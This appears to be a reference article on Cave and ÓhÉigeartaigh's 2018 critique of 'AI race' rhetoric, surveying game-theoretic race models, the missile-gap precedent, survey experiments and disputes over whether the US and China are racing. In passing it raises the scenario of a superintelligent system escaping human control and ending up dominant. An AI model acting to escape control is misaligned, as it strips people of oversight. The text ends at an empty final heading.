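# Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's critique of "AI race" rhetoric

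## The 2018 paper and its argument in outline

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race can make that development more dangerous, whether or not anybody is racing. They warned in particular that developers might skimp on safety and governance to move faster, and that the risk of conflict might rise. The paper was an early statement of this critique of "AI race" rhetoric, and writers on AI policy still cite it.

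Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were both executive directors of research centres at the University of Cambridge, Cave at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and ÓhÉigeartaigh at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They dated the paper 15 November 2017 and presented it in New Orleans the following February at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two scientific societies for computing and AI had set up. The paper takes up only pages 36 to 40 of the proceedings. According to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018), it shared the conference's best paper award with a technical paper on showing people how trial-and-error learning systems work. The prize's sponsor was the Partnership on AI, which CSER described as an organisation of the world's leading AI firms, and those firms were among the competitors the paper was about.

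### The setting in 2017

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan" to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's later co-authors, dates American fears of losing an AI race from that plan. US defence circles took notice at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

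Then in September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In the slides for his talk *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, ÓhÉigeartaigh put that remark next to a line from the Chinese plan about building a "first-mover advantage". The two quotations are typical of the rhetoric he and Cave were reacting to.

Companies were also competing to hire from a limited number of talented AI researchers. Other talk of a race had less evidence behind it. That same year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work; the Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb.) One official later concluded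 that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer retells.

Others shared the worry of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who both took part in a workshop on avoiding a race for transformative AI, along with participants from Japan, Slovakia and Peking University. In their summary of the workshop, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, warned that developers might ignore or underestimate safety procedures for the sake of speed, and that most people might never share in the technology's benefits.

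### Talk of a race and an actual race

Race rhetoric, also called race framing or the race narrative, describes AI development as a contest that one side must win. In an actual race, competitors speed up in order to be first, whatever they say about it. For example, a chief executive who tells a parliament that the country must beat China is using race rhetoric, while a laboratory that brings a release forward by two months because a rival is about to launch is racing.

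Either can exist without the other:

| | Competitors speed up in order to be first | Competitors do not |
|---|---|---|
| **People describe it as a race** | The American and Soviet space race of the 1960s | The race between the United States and China to AGI, on ÓhÉigeartaigh's later view of it |
| **People do not describe it as a race** | An invented case: two companies both cut testing short to launch first, and tell the public only that their products are useful | An invented case: several laboratories publish their results and release each system when its tests are finished |

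Whether the United States and China are actually racing is disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a fuller statement of this position, which holds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more cautious. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. Anyone who thinks Beijing is already racing would classify the case as a real race rather than as race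 rhetoric without a race. Speeches in Washington would sound the same either way, so they are poor evidence of a race.

On the definition used here, a competitor who speeds up by hiring more engineers and keeps every safety test is still racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. That may well be true of most racers, but if it were part of what the word means, "racing leads to corner-cutting" would be true by definition, and how often competitors race without cutting corners would not be a question that evidence could answer.

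### What the racers are after

The *strategic advantage* in the paper's title is a lead in AI that gives a state or company lasting economic, military or political power over its rivals. It is often discussed alongside a stronger notion, "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A lead can matter a great deal without being decisive in Bostrom's sense. For example, Britain's head start in the Industrial Revolution gave it an empire and a navy, but it still had rivals.

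In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to one another, with no fixed finish line. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that people used the rhetoric of a race for strategic advantage "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly", so "arms race" covers only part of their subject. Still, a race for advantage could set off an arms race. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility that the first to reach superintelligence could dominate the world risks starting one. A race for advantage could also create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe and respond in kind.

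ÓhÉigeartaigh's slides also help separate ordinary commercial competition from a race. He puts "races" in quotation marks when he lists AI activity at the time: national strategies, the hunt for research talent, business applications and emerging markets. He grants that competition can drive innovation, and he sees "many different competitions with different (changing) leaders". A race to AGI might be different. Beside the note "Beliefs matter", he asks whether such a race would leave room for many winners or whether one leader could become unassailable.

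The slides do not give the reason, but it is easy to infer. A company with the second-best phone can try again next year, but a government that believes second place in AI means permanent subordination does not expect another chance. It will therefore accept risks that the phone company would not, even if it is wrong about what winning would bring.

### The argument in its own order

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh start by observing that people increasingly talk about AI as a race for strategic advantage. They write that this talk "reflects real shifts in strategy", and point to the competition for researchers and to China's announced goals. ÓhÉigeartaigh used the word "fiction" years later, to describe the narrower story of a race towards *decisive* advantage.

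Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh next assess two kinds of risk, those posed by the race narrative and those posed by an actual competitive race. The short abstract on the conference's award page mentions only the first kind. They added the second in the abstract in the published proceedings, giving corner-cutting and conflict as examples.

The distinction between the harms of race rhetoric and the harms of an actual race matters because either can occur without the other. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody is racing, for instance by persuading a legislature to drop a safety rule. If everybody were racing and nobody mentioned it, there would still be pressure to skip tests. Finding out what China is really doing therefore cannot, on its own, settle whether race rhetoric is harmful.

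How much harm the rhetoric adds depends partly on whether two governments would have raced without it. If they would have, dropping the word "race" changes little. Defenders of the framing also have a good reply, which is that if a rival is pulling ahead, somebody has to say so. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body advising the US government, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". That warning could be true and useful to the people who had to act on it, and still push both countries to hurry. Even if such warnings are true, a critic of race rhetoric can answer the defenders, but only by showing either that the hurry does more harm than the warning does good, or that the same warning could be given in words that cause less hurry.

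In his slides, ÓhÉigeartaigh lists safety, fair deployment, the sharing of expertise, and tensions and conflict under "Concerns around a race to AGI", and then asks, "What if race is won?" This last concern differs from the others because even a careful and peaceful race might leave one company or state with power over everybody else. Rendall and colleagues develop the point for states. International relations are now anarchic, meaning that no ruler stands above the states, and a country with a decisive advantage could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, it might itself end up at the top.

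Many defenders of racing favor it because winning could matter enormously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and that the United States should build computing and energy capacity on a vast scale to beat China. The critics agree that winning could matter enormously, but they disagree with him about whether racing improves the odds of a good winner by more than it raises the odds of a disaster on the way, and about whether the rival would have been racing at all if left alone.

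After discussing the risks, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh turn to what the research community can do about them. In the slides, ÓhÉigeartaigh's list of things to do now begins with rhetoric, ahead of cooperation, models of sharing and openness, global engagement and the study of precedents. Researchers were a sensible audience because companies were competing to hire them and their objections could influence company decisions. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, recounts that Google withdrew from Maven, a US military AI project, after its employees protested. The paper ends with a brief look at other ways to frame the development of powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration.

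### How others took it up

Thilo Hagendorff's review of 21 sets of AI ethics guidelines shows how marginal the subject was at the time. He counted 17 that dealt with privacy and seven that dealt with military uses, dual use (technology with both civilian and military uses) or an AI arms race.

Hagendorff gave the AI race its own section and cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh for the point that both the narrative and an actual race carry risks. He went further than they had, arguing that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely and leads people to see competitors as enemies. He also thought that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself", which puts him in the top left square of the table. He supported his claims with argument and general findings about how people treat outsiders, but did not test the hypothesis by comparing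 laboratories or governments that had adopted race rhetoric with others that had not.

A similar case reached foreign-policy readers in April 2019 through a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which CNAS (2019), a Washington security think tank, also promoted. According to the essay, the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind. This is a stronger claim than the one in Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's abstract, which lists the risks of racing without ranking them against the risk of losing. A defender of the race framing could accept everything in the abstract and still reject the essay's ranking.

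Other writers extended the critique to similar metaphors. *Against the new space race* argues that comparing AI to the space race makes technology look like a zero-sum game, in which one country's gain is another's loss, and puts pressure on governments to regulate less. The 2018 paper is also cited in technical policy work, including *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on weakened risk thresholds for AI.

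In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026), the University of Cambridge's school of public policy, published an anthology that argues against treating AI as a zero-sum competition. Its contributors include the strategist Lawrence Freedman, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their warning that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. ÓhÉigeartaigh now makes the same charge against the story of a race for decisive advantage, arguing that people who believe it may bring that race about.

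## How talk of a race could lead to corner-cutting and conflict

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true because people act on it. In a bank run, for example, customers who expect a sound bank to fail all withdraw their money, and so the bank fails. Critics think race rhetoric can work in the same way. For talk alone to cause the corner-cutting or conflict that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared, three things have to be true:

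1. Talk of a race changes what people in governments and companies believe about their rivals.
2. Those beliefs change their choices about speed, secrecy and safety.
3. Those choices make an accident or a war more likely.

Any of these steps could fail on its own. For instance, a minister might be fully convinced that China is racing to develop AI but have no say in how long a laboratory tests its models.

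### Does talk change beliefs?

The main objection is that competition causes the talk, rather than the reverse. Two companies bidding for the same researchers will call each other rivals, and they would keep bidding if everybody stopped using the word "race". Governments also have intelligence agencies, so they should not need speeches to find out what a rival is doing.

Still, talk of a race could be both a symptom of competition and a cause of it. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI, and found that competition was the most common. They hold that such narratives "reflect and shape" public perceptions. Their counts show how common the framing was, but not whether it shaped those perceptions or reflected them.

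Talk probably matters most where the facts are hard to check. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, points out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match them. Public impressions of China's AI were already questionable in a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, about 53% of the Americans asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while only 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of their own country. Zhang and Dafoe cited an estimate that China had about half of America's AI capability. They suggested that news stories about China catching up might explain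 the answers, but they did not test this.

Reassuring talk can fail to change a rival's beliefs. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and it did. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and went on to run the largest bioweapons programme in history. Rivals might be just as suspicious of a government that stopped talking about an AI race.

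### How beliefs could lead to corner-cutting

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. They thank ÓhÉigeartaigh and one other person for discussions.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

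A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose your rival has *c* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.1. You have *c* = 0.5, so you can win only if you set *s* below 0.4. Winning at *s* = 0.39 is worth 0.39 to you, while letting the rival win is worth 0.5(1 − *e*). If *e* is 0.1, letting the rival win is worth 0.45, so you hold back. If *e* is 0.4, it is worth only 0.30, so you cut safety. Your decision changes at *e* = 0.22. Cutting safety raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 61%, even though neither team's ability to build AI has changed. This example is not an equilibrium, because it holds the rival's safety fixed.

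A real rival would respond by cutting its own safety, so Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With the illustration's lead of 0.1, the stronger team chooses total safety at *e* = 0.1, but at *e* = 0.4 its safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%.

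Rhetoric could plausibly affect *e*, though it is not part of the model. A speaker who says that the free world will not survive a Chinese victory is urging the audience to set *e* close to 1. A defender of the race framing can reply that *e* ought to be high if a rival's victory really would be that bad, and that the speaker is only describing the stakes. The model cannot settle this disagreement because it takes *e* as given.

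More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose that no team's capability is known, even to itself, that capabilities range from 0 to 1, and that *e* is 1. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving *e* reduces the chance with two teams to zero. More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

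Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity *e* = 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no capabilities, but knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only their own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

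Every team in the model is already racing, and the information concerns only how capable each team is. Learning that a rival is not racing at all could have the opposite effect, so the result may not count against critics of race rhetoric, who generally want governments to find out more about their rivals.

The model also assumes that skipping precautions speeds up development. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise says that the race framework "corrodes safety by rewarding speed over caution". But unreliable systems can seriously harm their owners' interests, so even a competitor in a race has reason to be careful. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that lower safety thresholds may be what puts the United States at a disadvantage against China, since adversaries could exploit the weaknesses of hastily adopted AI. If so, fear of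 falling behind would be self-fulfilling in a second way, by leading the country to lower those thresholds.

Not every competitor who is behind cuts corners. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind gambles on risky technology if the rivals are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the state is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up.

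### Why the type of game matters

How much beliefs about a rival's plans matter depends on the game the two sides are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it does not. The two games can differ in a single number, the value of racing alone:

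| What happens | Worth to you in a trust dilemma | Worth to you in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| You race and the rival holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| You hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The trust-dilemma numbers are from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), with the 2 and the 0 assigned here as their description of the game requires. The 12 is invented for comparison.

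In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives you a higher payoff whether you expect the rival to hold back (12 instead of 10) or to race (1 instead of 0), so nothing anyone says about the rival's intentions changes your decision to race.

In the trust dilemma, talk of a race can start one that neither side wanted. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to you and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so you should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. Talk would have to push *p* below that threshold to start a race, which means making you almost certain that the rival was racing. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one in two, and much milder talk could start a race.

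Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, and that racing to build it is unwise even for the state likely to win. Advocates of racing assume it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If they are right, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own democracy.

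One reply starts from a case in their own paper, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its survival will then go ahead, even though it thinks China will probably hold back. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This is still compatible with a trust dilemma, but the confidence required is much higher than one in nine, which leaves far more room for rhetoric to do damage.

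A state that also wants to dominate might accept the 10% risk even if it were sure its rival would hold back, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman exclude this possibility by assuming that states seek security, not expansion. Advocates of racing usually present the American case this way, but some governments may think differently.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the type of game vary. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A trust dilemma appears only for some combinations of the cost of catastrophe, the gap between the states and the winner's advantage. Both states race if they are close together in the race and neither thinks a catastrophe would cost enough to outweigh the prize. Both pause if they think the cost is high enough. In between, the leader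 may pause while the state behind it races. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous.

They also point out that states act on these costs as they perceive them. Talk could therefore matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, by changing what leaders think the outcomes are worth. Stories in which the winner takes everything would encourage racing, and warnings about catastrophe would discourage it.

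### Conflict and the "missile gap"

Race rhetoric could raise the risk of war by worsening the security dilemma. A state that builds powerful AI for its own defence cannot easily prove that it will never use the AI to attack, and a rival that has heard talk of winning may see this work as proof of hostile intent.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the system was ready, rather than try to catch up. A state could race without much risk of such an attack only if its rivals did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. Public rhetoric makes the first two less likely. Katzke and Futerman say that China and Russia have reason to worry about statements like that of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,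 who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a real case of a government speeding up because of a mistaken belief about its rival. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own and first tested one successfully in November 1958.

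In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later revealed the figures in his memoir.

The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that America did not need to rush its missile build-up to deter a Soviet first strike. The rush did hasten the arrival of an age when a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The US Army and Navy had doubted that the missile gap existed, but officials sidelined their objections.

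This is good evidence that beliefs about a rival can change how fast a country moves, but weaker evidence that rhetoric creates those beliefs. The estimates behind the fear were secret, and the Soviet test and Sputnik were real achievements. Some of the misleading talk came from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Better intelligence might have helped more than different rhetoric.

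The missile gap is also only a partial example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Soviets did not have the lead that Americans feared, but they began a large build-up of their own some years later, so the belief in a missile race came true. It is hard to say how much of that build-up was a response to the American one.

Correcting the mistake was also risky. On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that America was ahead. Soviet leaders may have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and it may have added to the tensions that led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

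One mistaken race also does not show that most races are mistaken. The Bulletin article accepts that some sprints are justified. American officials have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. They expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Even a real increase in speed might not make war more likely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether the greatest dangers come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot tell how close their rivals are. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, getting through it quickly could be safer.

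### Tests of race framing

History cannot easily separate the effect of talk from everything else that was happening at the time, but a randomised experiment can. Zhang and Dafoe included one in their survey, published as GovAI (2019), which used a sample of 2,000 American adults from the polling company YouGov. Everybody read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and each of three other groups read one additional message:

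- **Stay ahead:** America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** an arms race could lead to catastrophic accidents. The text quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** the same warning about accidents, followed by a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

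Each group contained about 500 people. They then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The weighted answers in GovAI's *Appendix B* come to roughly the following:

| Message | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
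|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The "stay ahead" message, the closest to ordinary race rhetoric, did not make people more supportive of military AI. Only the war-risk message had a statistically clear effect, and it reduced support for investment. GovAI reports a 27% reduction, which matches a fall in the average answer from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2, and describes the decrease as slight in its own summary. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but had no clear effect, so the war-risk result may be due to the choice of quotation or to chance.

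The experiment is seriously limited as a test of race framing, because even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning. It therefore measures only the effect of an extra message on people who have already heard about a race. A better test would leave the race out of the control text and ask people what they thought China was doing. It would also include officials and engineers, whose choices matter more directly than those of the general public.

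Beliefs about what a rival is doing may have a larger effect than slogans. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. That fits the claim that beliefs about rivals change what people want, although the case was hypothetical and the poll did not test whether race rhetoric produces such beliefs. Respondents in neither survey were asked whether they would accept fewer safety tests to get the weapons sooner.

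## Whether AI development is a race or an arms race

Many specialists reject the premise that an "AI arms race" is beginning, which Zhang and Dafoe gave to everyone they surveyed. Some object to the words "race" and "arms race", while others dispute claims about what China is doing.

### Is it an arms race?

The usual objection to "arms race" is that AI is not a weapon. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes the Cambridge researcher Heather Roff, who wrote that technological competition across whole economies "is not really an arms race".

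Paul Scharre of CNAS made the same objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are used in almost every industry, rather than to a missile or a tank. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real contest is over which armed forces can adopt it successfully.

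A technology can change who holds power without being a weapon, as Scharre's own history shows. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900, after the Industrial Revolution, Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Scharre accepts that countries may well be in a "technology race" to adopt AI, so he objects mainly to the word "arms".

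The term "arms race" fits some parts of AI development. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) described clear military competition between the United States, China and Russia in robotics and autonomous systems. Contributors to *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025), a forum in an academic journal, would replace the single "AI arms race" with several overlapping AI-assisted contests, such as those in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. Two states that build drone swarms in response to each other are in an arms race even if most of their AI industry makes civilian products.

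Stefka Schmid and three colleagues proposed a different name, a "geopolitical innovation race", in an article that PEASEC, their research group, announced in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*. They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, asking whether one side's gain is another's loss, who works with whom, what motivates the competitors, and what they take AI to be. Three of the four, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, summarise the results in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*.

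The three governments wavered between treating AI as a contest over relative advantage and treating it as a source of shared gains. They wanted prosperity and status as well as security, and usually described AI as a key technology for the whole economy. Chinese documents occasionally mentioned AI weapons such as "killer bees". All three governments played down how much their research depended on foreign partners.

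Strategy papers show how governments want others to see their plans, which may differ from what they do. The official papers the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT made AGI a common subject in Washington. The new name also keeps the word "race", although Schmid and colleagues think this metaphor helps turn innovation into a geopolitical matter.

### Do the competitors want the same thing?

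Competitors in a race are all trying to reach the same place. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society describes the usual American view that the United States and China are competing to reach AGI, and that whoever gets there first will gain a permanent strategic advantage. He thinks the competition is real but that parts of this view need a closer look.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the two countries "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership". Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, says that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

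Neither argument shows that there is no race at all. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races between the two countries, including one to integrate AI into the economy and one to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. Rivals can also pursue the same kind of power in different ways.

Whether AI development is a race can depend on what counts as winning. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. China is certainly competing over whose technology the world uses. Most of its leading models are free to download and adapt, and Chan reports that they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. So a person could reasonably believe that China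 is racing for customers but not to AGI.

### Is there a finish line?

The space race had an obvious end, a landing on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such end, only a continuing accumulation of capabilities. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, agrees that there is no "shiny medal for first place". This objection applies to the term "race" but not to "arms race", because arms races have no fixed finish line either.

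People who believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible place the finish line at the point where one side becomes too powerful to challenge. Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways this might happen. A superintelligence might find cyberattacks that cripple a rival's military command, or it might improve itself, perhaps within weeks or hours, until its owner had a scientific lead that nobody could close.

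The value of a head start depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one country is six months ahead and both improve at the same rate. If some measure of capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead on that measure. If self-improving AI makes it double every month, the same six months put the leader ahead by a factor of 64. The leader then has six months to use a far more capable system than the follower's.

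Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would bring such growth. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become bottlenecks. In that case, the follower would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. Studying past weapons can't settle the question, because no past weapon designed its successor.

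Even a factor of 64 would not automatically bring domination. America's head start with the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Arbel and Tokson say that for a lasting win, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Much of China's nuclear arsenal is not on a network that a cyberattack could reach. A believer in decisive advantage can answer that a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. Arbel and Tokson grant that a superintelligence's strategic advantages could be enormous, but object that deploying one before anybody knows how to control it would be reckless.

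In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen points out that the race for the bomb mattered during the Second World War, because the war would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built one first. Coming second mattered less in the Cold War. He concludes that the metaphor's accuracy depends on whether AI will be more important than nuclear weapons, and on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival. The second condition is political, so a technical forecast cannot establish whether it holds.

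### Can anyone keep a lead?

Arbel and Tokson's strongest evidence is how quickly knowledge of AI spreads. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its method, but rivals could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way. A leader who speeds up may therefore speed up its followers too.

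Arbel and Tokson also give two counterexamples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the method for printing the most advanced chips), in which a few companies and countries have kept their lead for decades. They attribute this to factories, huge investments and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

The best reply to them, however, is that AI depends on those chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that advances in method usually spread or get stolen quickly, but argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and America is well ahead in computing power. Even if two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run many more copies and so do more with them. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 made computing power less important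 by shifting competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. But according to Astral Codex Ten, there is no strong evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently.

The idea of a single winner is weaker in business. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product becomes only slightly more valuable to each user as more people join. Customers can switch to a cheaper model, and the top-ranked companies change often. A lead could still matter for reasons other than profit. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute takes the contest with China seriously partly because it affects the ethical character of a technology that will shape much of people's lives. That effect could continue after the leader is overtaken.

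### Does going faster help the racer?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people may be racing without being in a situation that rewards racing. The other critics mostly don't address this possibility. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

Her title comes from a second comparison, in which several cities each haul a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get its treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities do it is a poor reason to bring in the biggest horse you can find.

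Grace's point matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals who will supposedly never slow down. Both justifications hold only if racing is in the racers' interest. If it is not, a rival might be persuaded to slow down.

The best reply is that a careful country might suffer from a careless one's mistakes. If someone less responsible will build dangerous AI anyway, perhaps it is better to build it first. Grace took up this worry in a 2023 essay for Time, comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks that Bob might run and that he himself can sprint more carefully than Bob, but his own sprint could break the ice under everyone.

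Grace lists several factors that determine whether an AI developer should race, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one developer's precautions protect the others, and whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster. She does not estimate them in either essay, so her argument shows that "they are racing, so we must" is a bad inference, but not that slowing down is always the better choice.

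### Why the story is familiar

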